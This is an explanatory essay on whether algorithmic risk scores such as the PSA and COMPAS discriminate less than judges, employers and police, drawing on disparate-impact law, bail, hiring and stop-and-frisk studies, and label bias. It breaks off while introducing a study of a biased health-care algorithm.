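# Do Algorithmic Predictions Discriminate Less Than Human Decision Makers?

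## What is being compared, and what counts as discrimination

Judges, employers, lenders and child protection workers make decisions based on forecasts of what someone will do. American criminal justice has had statistical models that compute such forecasts from recorded facts since the 1920s, and lenders, employers and welfare agencies now use them too. One dispute is whether these models treat racial groups more evenly than the judge or loan officer who would otherwise decide alone. Much of the evidence comes from criminal courts, where researchers can check forecasts against definite outcomes, such as a missed court date or a new arrest.

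### A bail hearing

Suppose police in an American city arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. Within a day or two, a judge decides what happens to him until his trial. The judge can release him on his promise to return, add a condition such as a location monitor, require cash bail, or keep him in jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) point out in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the judge's task here is narrower than at sentencing. The judge considers whether the man will return to court and whether he will endanger anyone before then, and leaves remorse and just punishment for later.

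The judge has a file. It lists the shoplifting charge, another case still open, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and a court date he missed last year. The judge also has the man himself: his race, his clothes, how he stands, whether he looks sorry. These are salient cues, things a decision maker notices easily whether or not they predict anything. (The charge is a salient cue as well, although it is in the file.)

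Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, write a statistical tool's forecast as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and a judge's forecast as g(X, U, ε). U is real information that is not in the file, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise from factors that sway the judge's forecast but predict little or nothing, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. The functions f and g also differ, because a judge, unlike a formula, may weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next.

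Judges aren't told which cues are informative (U) and which are noise (ε). Remorse and demeanour look much alike to a judge, yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi classify one as U and the other as ε. Removing what judges pick up beyond the file reduces accuracy if most of it is U. If most of it is ε, and some of that noise is a reaction to race, removing it should make the forecast both more accurate and fairer.

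### What a risk score is

A risk score is a number, computed from recorded facts, that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss court or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is one of the best known in American bail courts. Its official guide, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), shows how every point is assigned, so anyone can score the man in the example by hand.

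| Recorded fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another case open | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

The shoplifting charge adds no points, because the PSA counts the current charge only if it is violent, and then only towards the warning flag for violence, which takes four points to raise. Without the open case, his new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 3. The PSA does not use his race, neighbourhood, job or schooling, but it does use his record, which police, prosecutors and earlier judges all helped create.

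The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013 from 1.5 million case records. Only about half were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, because in the others the data were incomplete or the person had stayed in jail and so had no chance to miss court. Each locality draws up its own table matching scores to release conditions, but the judge makes the decision, weighing the scores along with other information, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that by 2021 more than 66 million people lived in places that used the tool.

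The other tool that dominates the debate is COMPAS, which the company Equivant (formerly Northpointe) sells to predict recidivism, meaning a return to crime. Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. COMPAS became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants high risk more often than white ones.

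Neither tool is what most people now mean by artificial intelligence. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an event, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them up. The design of COMPAS relies more on criminologists' judgement about what matters. Machine learning, in which a computer searches through many possible formulas for the one that predicts best, is rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe another, a New York City bail tool they helped develop, though its users see only a weighted list.

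Researchers often use machine learning when they test whether an algorithm could outperform judges. Their results show what a well-built tool might do, but may not hold for a nine-item checklist.

### The case for the score and the case against it

The argument that algorithms discriminate less starts from accuracy. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules generally did as well or better. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite his book as the start of decades of research with similar findings. A formula also gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, and it has no group of its own to favor. If part of the error in a judge's forecast is a reaction to the defendant's race, a forecast that doesn't take race into account removes that part. An auditor can test the rule for any remaining bias, and a programmer can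 change it. But Meehl's evidence concerns only accuracy, and a forecast can become more accurate on average while its errors fall more heavily on one group.

Critics reply that criminal records themselves reflect discrimination. If police stop and arrest Black people more readily, a Black man builds up a longer record than a white man who behaves the same way, and a formula that counts prior convictions gives him a higher risk score. Because the score looks like arithmetic, they say, it is harder to challenge than a judge's prejudice, especially when a company keeps the formula secret. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that criminal history had become a proxy for race, meaning that it carries information about race even when race itself is left out. He wrote in 2015 that risk tools would "unquestionably aggravate the already intolerable racial imbalance in our prison populations."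 Sonja Starr, another legal scholar, had objected in 2014 to sentencing people on demographic and economic traits, which she considered open discrimination made to look scientific.

The most widely heard warning came from the US attorney general, Holder (2014), in *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense*. Holder feared that basing sentences on education, economic background or neighbourhood would worsen disparities that were already too common. In the same speech he praised the use of risk scores in parole decisions and in programmes that prepare prisoners for release, so he did not oppose the scores as such. He also objected, for reasons unrelated to race, to punishing anyone for "a future crime that has not taken place."

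These objections do not all apply to the same tools. Some sentencing instruments use the suspect factors Holder lists, but the PSA uses none of them. Harcourt's point about criminal history does apply to the PSA, because most of its nine factors come from a person's criminal record.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race or another protected trait. Disparate impact means an adverse effect on a protected group, intended or not, that no legitimate aim justifies.

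The Supreme Court established the idea of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a case about a North Carolina power station where both kinds of discrimination occurred. Until July 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at the station only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the departments reserved for whites. This was disparate treatment, practised openly. That month, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans job discrimination, took effect. The company ended the racial restriction and required a high school diploma of anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. New recruits to the better departments also had to pass two aptitude tests.

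The new rules applied to everyone alike, but in North Carolina in 1960, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not dispute that finding but still ruled against Duke Power. It held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation," unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. Duke Power had never seriously studied whether its requirements did, and white employees without diplomas, hired before the requirement existed, were doing the work well and winning promotion.

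Both critics and defenders of algorithms can cite *Griggs*. A diploma rule is a crude prediction from recorded facts. Duke Power's rule did not use race, and the company applied it consistently, and it still carried the effects of segregated schooling into workers' pay, as critics expect a risk score to do. But the Court also called tests useful, and asked for proof that they measured what the job required. The builders of a risk score usually have some evidence that it predicts the event in question, while Duke Power had no such evidence for its rule. So the dispute shifts to whether that event is the right one to predict, and whether another rule would serve the purpose with less harm.

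Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). An executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts," in the words of the Department of Education (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department declared that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidance on hiring practices. But the statute remains in force. The law firm Ogletree explains that a worker who identifies a practice with a disparate impact can still require the employer to justify it, and can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

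The line between intentional discrimination and disproportionate harm is itself unsettled. In October 2026 the Supreme Court took up a school admissions case on whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intent (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

Title VII regulates employers but not bail decisions, so researchers who study courts borrow disparate impact as a measure, whether or not anyone could sue over it.

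### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the raw disparity, the difference between groups in how often a decision goes against them. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that Black Americans are 13 percent of the population and 33 percent of state prisoners. A raw disparity can reflect biased decisions, real differences in behaviour, or differences produced by earlier discrimination, and we cannot separate these causes using the disparity alone.

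Researchers adjust the raw disparity between groups in one of two ways. Risk-adjusted disparity is the gap between groups in the treatment of people with the same estimated risk. Outcome-adjusted disparity is the gap between groups in the treatment of people who would in fact behave the same way, such as the gap in release rates among defendants who would all return to court.

The two can differ widely, even though they sound nearly identical. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 defendants, and every defendant has either a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance of missing court. Group A has 50 people at each level, and group B has 80 at the low level and 20 at the high level. A judge releases all the low-risk people and jails all the high-risk people.

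- The raw disparity is 30 points: the judge releases 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B.
- The risk-adjusted disparity is zero, because people with equal risk get equal treatment.
- The outcome-adjusted disparity is 22 points. In group A, 60 people would return to court and the judge releases 40 of them, or 67 percent. In group B, 72 would return and the judge releases 64, or 89 percent.

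If the judge also releases 10 of the high-risk people in group A and none in group B, the risk-adjusted measure now shows the judge favouring group A. By the outcome-adjusted measure, group A still does worse, at 73 percent against 89 percent for group B. The measures disagree because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group for whom the event happens. More of group A has a high risk estimate, so more of its harmless members are detained.

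Each measure has a practical weakness. Risk adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of risk. If the estimate comes from arrest records skewed by policing, the adjustment can hide discrimination it is meant to detect. Outcome adjustment requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observes.

### Predicting well, beating people, changing decisions

People arguing about risk scores often mix up three questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate: how well the tool predicts, whether it does better than people, and what people do once they have it.

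The usual measure of prediction is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the predicted event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. A review of six bail tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values between 0.64 and 0.73, so these tools predict better than chance but still make many mistakes.

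Neither that result nor ProPublica's finding about COMPAS shows whether scores discriminate less than judges. A tool whose errors fall unevenly by race may still be an improvement if judges' errors fall more unevenly. Finding out requires measuring the judges on the same cases, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the results of such comparisons mixed.

Even when a tool discriminates less than judges do, a judge still decides whom to release or jail. The judge at the shoplifter's hearing sees him as well as his scores of 4 and 5, and can set the scores aside. Judges often do so, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

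## How race and other visible cues enter human judgement

The judge who sees the shoplifting defendant's file also sees his race. Economists distinguish three ways this can change the decision. The judge may dislike Black defendants or put less value on their freedom. The judge may hold a false belief about them, such as that they miss court far more often than they do. Or the judge may know the group's true average and use it to judge this man because information about him is weak, which is called statistical discrimination.

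A judge with better information about a defendant needs to rely less on beliefs about the defendant's group, whether those beliefs are true or false. But dislike of the group doesn't depend on what the judge knows.

### The arithmetic of a group average

The economist Edmund Phelps set out the idea in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain refined it five years later. A decision maker sees a signal about a person, such as a test result or a criminal record, which measures the thing that matters with some error. The best estimate that makes use of the person's group is then a weighted average:

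estimate = r × personal signal + (1 − r) × group average

The weight r is the signal's reliability, the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences between people rather than error. It ranges from 0 for an uninformative signal to 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose the average risk of missing court is 30 percent in one group and 40 percent in another, and one defendant from each group has a file that suggests a risk of 35 percent.

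| Reliability (r) | Estimate, group averaging 30 | Estimate, group averaging 40 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 31.5 | 38.5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 36 | 2 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The two men have identical files. If the judge jails anyone above 37 percent, then at a reliability of 0.3 one man goes home and the other goes to jail, and at 0.8 both go home. The claim that better prediction displaces race rests on this calculation, in which the group average adds less to the prediction as the decision maker learns more about the person.

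A more reliable signal also reduces the harm from a false stereotype. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks the second group averages 50. The gap between the judge's estimates for the two men is then 14 points at a reliability of 0.3 and 4 points at 0.8. Better information doesn't reduce the effect of dislike in the same way, because a judge who in effect adds five points to every Black defendant's risk will still add them when the signal is perfect.

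The argument holds only if the signal means the same thing in both groups, which it won't if policing has skewed their records. Aigner and Cain examined the possibility that the signal's reliability can also differ between groups. Suppose two groups both average 40, and a defendant from each has a good file that points to 10. The judge's estimate falls to 16 for the defendant from a group whose files the judge finds 80 percent reliable, but only to 31 if the judge finds the group's files 30 percent reliable. A good file therefore helps a defendant less if the judge finds files from his group less reliable.

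Statistical discrimination by race in hiring is disparate treatment under American employment law, and an accurate group average is no defence. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, cite a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court barred an employer from setting pension terms based on the well-founded prediction that women live longer.

### Dislike or error among bail judges

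The three routes are hard to tell apart in real decisions because each can leave Black defendants in jail more often. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at outcomes instead. A judge who holds everyone to the same standard releases people up to the same level of risk in every group, so the riskiest white and the riskiest Black defendants the judge releases should get into trouble equally often. If the white defendants do so more often, the judge has been requiring Black defendants to be lower risk. This test can't use averages over everyone released, because one group may include more people who were clearly safe to release.

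Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, found a way to look at the borderline cases. Courts in Miami and Philadelphia assign bail cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The borderline defendants are those whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would not. In the 2017 working paper, releasing a borderline white defendant raised the chance of a new arrest before the case ended by 24.6 percentage points. For a borderline Black defendant the figure was 4.9 points, too small to tell apart from zero. Accurate statistical discrimination could not by itself open a gap of nearly 20 points, because a judge who used group averages correctly would still stop at the same risk for both. (A simple comparison of released defendants suggested, if anything, bias against whites.)

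The remaining explanations are dislike and false belief, and Arnold and colleagues think false belief fits better. Inexperienced part-time judges showed much more bias than experienced ones. Judges showed no bias against Hispanic defendants, who are not especially common among the very highest-risk cases. Black defendants are more common among those cases, so a judge who generalises from them will exaggerate the risk of the whole group. Black judges seemed as biased as white ones, which also counts against simple dislike, although the estimates for each group of judges are very imprecise.

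Evidence from Wisconsin supports the same conclusion. Ash and Marangon (2024), in *Judging Disparities*, compared white and Black judges across about a million criminal cases from 2005 to 2017 and found no sign that either group punished defendants of the other race more harshly. Experienced judges followed predicted risk more closely when deciding whom to jail. Where a racial group made up few of the defendants, judges from that group responded more to risk among defendants of their own race, which is consistent with their being able to assess those defendants more reliably. Ash and Marangon infer that training judges to be less prejudiced would help less than giving them better information about risk. However, comparing white judges with Black judges cannot reveal a bias that both groups share.

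### Taking information away from employers

If employers behave as the formula predicts, hiding a fact about applicants should make race matter more. "Ban the box" laws provided a test. They remove the box about criminal convictions from job applications and make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask. Supporters hoped to help Black men in particular. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that a quarter of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6 percent of everyone else.

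Starr, the legal scholar who had objected to demographic factors in sentencing, and the economist Amanda Agan sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City. They sent them before and after laws took effect there in 2015 that barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. The applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly white name, and the researchers randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction. Many companies had never asked about convictions, so changes at those companies showed what would have happened without the laws.

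*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) found that employers who asked about criminal records were 63 percent more likely to call back applicants without a record. But at companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more after it. The working paper estimates that the gap grew by about 4 percentage points, in a setting where only around one application in ten led to a callback. It also finds some evidence that Black applicants without a record lost callbacks and white applicants with one gained them.

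The title of Agan and Starr's paper referred to statistical discrimination in 2016 and racial discrimination in 2018. The later wording suits the explanation they settled on, that employers act on "exaggerated impressions" of how much conviction rates differ by race. Employers appear to have fallen back on an inaccurate group average.

It is less clear whether this leaves anyone without a job. In *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) compared places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times and found that employment among young Black men without a college degree fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5 percent. Their working paper, *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, reported a fall of 2.3 points for similar Hispanic men.

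Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) found a similar drop for young Black men up to 2014, a rise of about two points from 2014 to 2019, and no reliable effect over the whole period. The early drop came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang doubt that laws affecting so few jobs could have had such a large effect. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected errors in the list of laws Doleac and Hansen had used. They report that the result held in the Current Population Survey, which Doleac and Hansen had relied on most, but disappeared in the much larger American Community Survey.

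These objections don't undermine the callback experiment, since it measured how employers treated otherwise identical applications. But a callback doesn't always lead to a job, and many employers seem to ignore the laws. Kaestner and Wang cite a count from Minneapolis and St Paul in which 21 percent of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016. It has not been established that these laws reduce employment, but the widening gap in callbacks is good evidence for the formula.

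### Giving employers more information

*Perceived Criminality, Criminal Background Checks, and the Racial Hiring Practices of Employers* (Holzer, Raphael and Stoll, 2006) found that employers who chose to check criminal records were more likely to hire Black workers, especially men. The pattern was stronger among employers who said they did not want to hire people with records. One would expect this if employers who cannot check avoid Black men as a precaution. But employers who check may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the finding is weaker evidence than an experiment.

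Drug tests offer cleaner evidence, because state laws changed how easily employers could use them. In *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, Wozniak (2015) found that laws favourable to testing raised Black employment by 7 to 30 percent in the industries that test, with the largest gains among less-skilled Black men. She also found signs that, without testing, employers hired white women in their place. Chicago Policy Review's *The Results Are In* (2013) gives the survey figures behind her argument, in which 12 percent of Black respondents and 13 percent of white respondents reported using drugs. An employer who knew this would have had no reason to treat race as a sign of drug use, so the tests seem to have corrected a false stereotype.

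More information about job applicants can help some members of a group and hurt others. Agan and Starr describe a study by the economist Keith Finlay of states that put criminal records online. Black men without records did better once employers could check, but the overall effect on young Black men's employment appeared to be negative, because those with records lost more. Better prediction shifts the disadvantage from the whole group to the members with bad records. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how those members got their records.

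A criminal record may also act as a salient cue in itself, with a stigma that goes beyond what it predicts. Researchers writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor gave personnel managers files on hypothetical applicants who had used illegal drugs. Some managers learned of the drug use from a criminal record check and others from social media posts. Managers were more reluctant to hire when the same conduct came with a criminal record.

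### Hiding race from prosecutors

Ban-the-box laws hide a job applicant's criminal record but leave race visible, whereas a California law passed in 2022 hides race from prosecutors. It requires them to make a first decision on whether to charge someone from a police narrative that omits race, skin colour and people's names. A prosecutor who cannot tell a suspect's race has to apply the same average to everyone, so the gap in the table should disappear even when the signal is poor.

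Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) built bc2, a program that uses a language model to black out the details California requires to be removed from police reports, and tested it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. California prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. On a national sample of police reports, it removed all the required details from 96.7 percent of narratives, but race may still show through in other details.

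Next, the researchers measured how well the remaining text revealed race. A second language model rated clues in 1,445 reports, such as clothing, neighbourhood and manner of speech, and a statistical model used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. The researchers compared people only within the same county and scored the predictions by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

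- With the full narrative, the AUC was 0.82.
- After the redactions that California requires, it was still 0.70.
- It fell to 0.63 when they also removed what bc2 blacks out beyond the state's list, mainly place names and further details of appearance.
- With only basic facts that a prosecutor must know, such as the alleged offence, it was 0.53.

The state's list leaves much racial information in place, much of it in street addresses and neighbourhood names. A language model may be better or worse than an experienced prosecutor at picking up these clues.

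None of this shows whether blinding changes decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, tested an earlier version of the redaction in one large district attorney's office and found that charging rates barely changed. They had found little sign of racial bias in that office beforehand, so the redaction had little to correct. A larger trial, which Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered under the title *Blind Justice*, planned to assign about 49,000 cases at random to blind or ordinary review. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results. They also suggest that in a county where most suspects are Black or Hispanic, a prosecutor may imagine that every redacted suspect is too and treat everyone more harshly, which would close the racial gap but make the decisions worse.

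### Cues that get too much weight

Even a decision maker who has the right information about a person can weigh it badly, relying on the most noticeable details rather than the most predictive ones.

The current charge is a good example. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' bail decisions with a model's forecasts for people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this research to describe "current offense bias," judges' tendency to treat high-risk people as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk people as high-risk when it is serious. A judge could easily make the first mistake at the shoplifter's hearing. Shoplifting sounds harmless, but the PSA, which ignores a current charge like his, gave him scores of 4 and 5 out of 6.

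Sunstein's other term, "mugshot bias," refers to the influence of a defendant's face. In later work on defendants in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict from booking photographs alone whom judges would detain. The photographs accounted for up to half of the variation in detention that was predictable from the data. The two features that stood out were a well-groomed appearance and a fuller face. Judges were less likely to jail people with either one, and neither was simply a proxy for race.

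Other facial cues are racial, but comparing Black and white defendants can miss their effect. In 2004, the psychologist Irene Blair and her colleagues studied young men in Florida prisons. After accounting for criminal history, they found that Black and white prisoners had received similar sentences, but that within each race, men with more typically African features were serving longer ones. Men one standard deviation above their own group's average for these features were serving seven or eight months more than men one standard deviation below it.

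In 2006, Jennifer Eberhardt and her colleagues found a starker pattern in death penalty cases from Philadelphia. They asked students to rate photographs of Black men for how stereotypically Black they looked, without telling them that the men were convicted murderers. Among the 44 men whose victims were white, juries had sentenced to death 58 percent of the half rated more stereotypical and 24 percent of the other half. When the victims were Black, appearance made no difference. The sample is small, and a death sentence is more about punishment than prediction. Still, a formula that uses only criminal records could not have taken these men's faces into account.

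This leaves open whether judges gain more than they lose from what they see. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what judges would do instead of what defendants would do. The model learned judges' habits from recorded facts such as age, charge and criminal history, and had no data on the defendant's manner or appearance, or on the judge's mood that day. The researchers then imagined a court that released people in the order of this model's predictions, starting with those whom judges were most likely to release.

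The imitation did much better than the judges, when it should have done worse if judges depart from their habits because they have noticed something useful. In the notation of the bail example, the departures contained more ε than U. The psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote about the same effect in 1971 under the name "judgmental bootstrapping."

The model that imitated judges pooled the decisions of many of them, so part of its advantage may come from averaging out their differences. It also kept every mistake that judges make consistently. If judges habitually give too much weight to the current charge, the model does too. The test is therefore evidence that judges' departures from their habits mostly don't help, but not that the habits are fair.

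### Why "furtive movements" can hide a disparity

A cue that misleads the decision maker can also mislead the researcher. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) examines 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who suspects that a stopped person has a weapon may frisk them by patting down their outer clothing. Officers found a weapon in only 1.7 percent of frisks. They frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people.

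The usual way to test for discrimination is to adjust for every recorded factor and see whether race still matters. That method shrinks the gap with white pedestrians to 3 or 4 percentage points. When Jung and colleagues adjusted only for the estimated chance that the person was carrying a weapon, the gap grew to about 15 points.

Much of the discrepancy comes from boxes that officers tick on a form after each stop, including one for "furtive movements." In a hypothetical example, officers stop 100 Black and 100 white people, all equally likely to be armed. They tick "furtive movements" for 60 of the Black people and 30 of the white people, and the movements are unrelated to weapons. They frisk everyone with a tick and one in five of the rest, for a total of 68 Black people and 44 white people.

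A researcher who adjusts for the tick finds no racial gap, because officers frisked everyone with a tick and one in five people without one, in both groups. Yet officers frisked 24 more Black people than white people for a reason that does not predict weapons, and a researcher who adjusted only for risk would still find all 24. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls the mistake of adjusting for such a factor included-variable bias. A researcher studying *Griggs* would have made the same mistake by comparing only workers with diplomas, which would have hidden the effect of Duke Power's diploma rule.

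Jung and colleagues avoid this with a method they call risk-adjusted regression, which counts each recorded factor only to the extent that it predicts a weapon. They built a model of weapon risk from stops in 2008 and 2009 and used it to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in the next two years. Then they compared how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated risk. The adjusted gap is larger than the raw one because the white people whom police stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed, yet officers frisked them less often.

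The estimate of risk is the weak point, because nobody knows whether the people whom officers did not frisk had weapons. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people whom a decision maker has already picked out. Officers may also have noticed things that the form does not record. To see how much such unrecorded information could matter, the researchers deleted the form's two sections on the circumstances of the stop, which hold 20 items, and measured how much the risk estimates changed. An error of that size would still leave a gap of at least 7.5 points.

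We can't tell from such a gap which of the three routes produced it. Officers might dislike Black pedestrians, or they might sincerely believe that nervous movements are a sign of a gun. The cause doesn't matter for disparate impact, because the aim of finding weapons does not justify the gap. Officers also paid little attention to risk. They frisked more than 40 percent of even the lowest-risk people, so a rule that had them frisk only people likely to be carrying weapons could have spared many people of every race.

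### What judges see that the file leaves out

In defence of human judgement, some cues seen only in person are informative. A defendant may explain that he missed court because he was in hospital, or bring a sister who promises to drive him there next time, and some bail judges use such information well. The predicted-judge test shows that judges' departures from habit do more harm than good overall, but it isn't evidence against any single cue of this kind.

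A study of misdemeanour bail hearings around Houston gives this reply some support but also raises new concerns. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who chose between releasing a person on a personal bond, which requires no money up front, and demanding cash bail. Short decision rules based on facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases could reproduce most decisions by most magistrates, but each magistrate seemed to follow different rules. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 percent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

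This inconsistency is not in itself racial discrimination, since chance in which magistrate hears a case can be equally unfair to everyone. But a defendant's freedom depends heavily on who is on duty, and using a single formula would remove that difference.

The decisions that no good short rule could explain support the magistrates, because they were often responses to real facts missing from the data. These decisions made up between 2 and 33 percent of each magistrate's cases. When the researchers checked the hearing records for a sample of them, they found an explanation for every one: an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not contain.

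Magistrates who have reasons for their decisions may still predict poorly. Manchanda and colleagues did not test whether these decisions led to fewer missed court dates or new arrests, whereas the New York test compared judges' decisions with what defendants went on to do. Some of the missing facts are also easy to record. If charges in a neighbouring county help a magistrate judge risk, the county can add them to the file so that a formula can use them too.

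## How a risk score is built, and where racial differences get in

The builders of a risk score choose a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict, and collect past cases that include it. They choose the inputs, fit a weight to each one, and set the threshold above which a score counts as high. Racial differences can enter at any of these steps.

### Choosing the label

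Courts want to predict crime, but nobody has a record of every crime. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson writes in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that most criminal risk tools therefore predict arrest, usually for any offence.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group commit one offence over the next two years. Police make an arrest for 30 percent of the offences in group A and 45 percent of those in group B, perhaps because more officers patrol the streets where group B lives. That produces 60 arrests in group A and 90 in group B, or arrest rates of 6 percent and 9 percent. A model that predicts arrest accurately will therefore rate group B as 50 percent riskier than group A, even though 20 percent of the people in each group offend.

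Checking the predictions against later arrests won't reveal the problem, because police do arrest more people in group B. Researchers call this problem label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome that matters. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes COMPAS as an unbiased measure of rearrest but a biased measure of reoffending.

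The same arrest figures could reflect a real difference in offending. If 20 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B offended, and police made arrests for 30 percent of offences in both groups, the arrest rates would again be 6 and 9 percent. Mayson wants people to distinguish these explanations because the remedies differ. A better label can remove a distortion caused by policing, but if offending rates really differ, an accurate model will reproduce the difference whatever its design. She attributes any such difference to poverty and segregation, not to an innate tendency.

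A builder who knew the 30 and 45 percent figures could divide each group's arrest rate by its own figure and recover the true 20 percent for both. But usually nobody knows these figures, and Mayson objects that adjusting scores without them just makes the scores match whatever the builder would like to be true.

Some labels depend less on the police than others. Courts record who fails to appear, so that label doesn't depend on what officers notice. However, the record may not separate a defendant who fled from one who had no way to get to court. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports that many people blame transport for missed appointments, and that Black residents of the Boston area tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents. A model could predict missed court dates accurately and still give Black defendants higher scores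 because of longer journeys to court, a problem that free rides might solve.

Arrest for any offence depends heavily on where police look. Mayson's example is marijuana. Black and white Americans use it at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often.

Some researchers consider arrest for a violent crime a sound label. Mayson calculated that the Black arrest rate for murder and for robbery in 2017 was about seven times the white rate, and these researchers would say that such gaps mostly reflect who commits the crimes. But Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, unexpectedly found that arrest for assaults and robbery was generally more likely when the offender was white. One possible reason is that police put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. A model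 trained on these arrests could understate the risk of Black offenders relative to white ones. The result is uncertain, because the direction of the gap changed with the sample of crimes they analysed.

Conviction requires a prosecutor and a court to agree with the police, which should filter out some baseless arrests. But convictions still leave out offences that the police missed. If 60 percent of arrests in the example led to conviction in both groups, the conviction rates would be 3.6 and 5.4 percent, and group B would still look 50 percent riskier than group A.

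### When cost stood in for illness

The error in a criminal justice label is hard to measure because true offending is not directly observed. This kind of error is easier to measure in health care, because hospitals record how ill patients are as well as how much their care costs.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to find patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. They had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Because a high score could get a patient extra care, the people harmed were those whose scores were too low.

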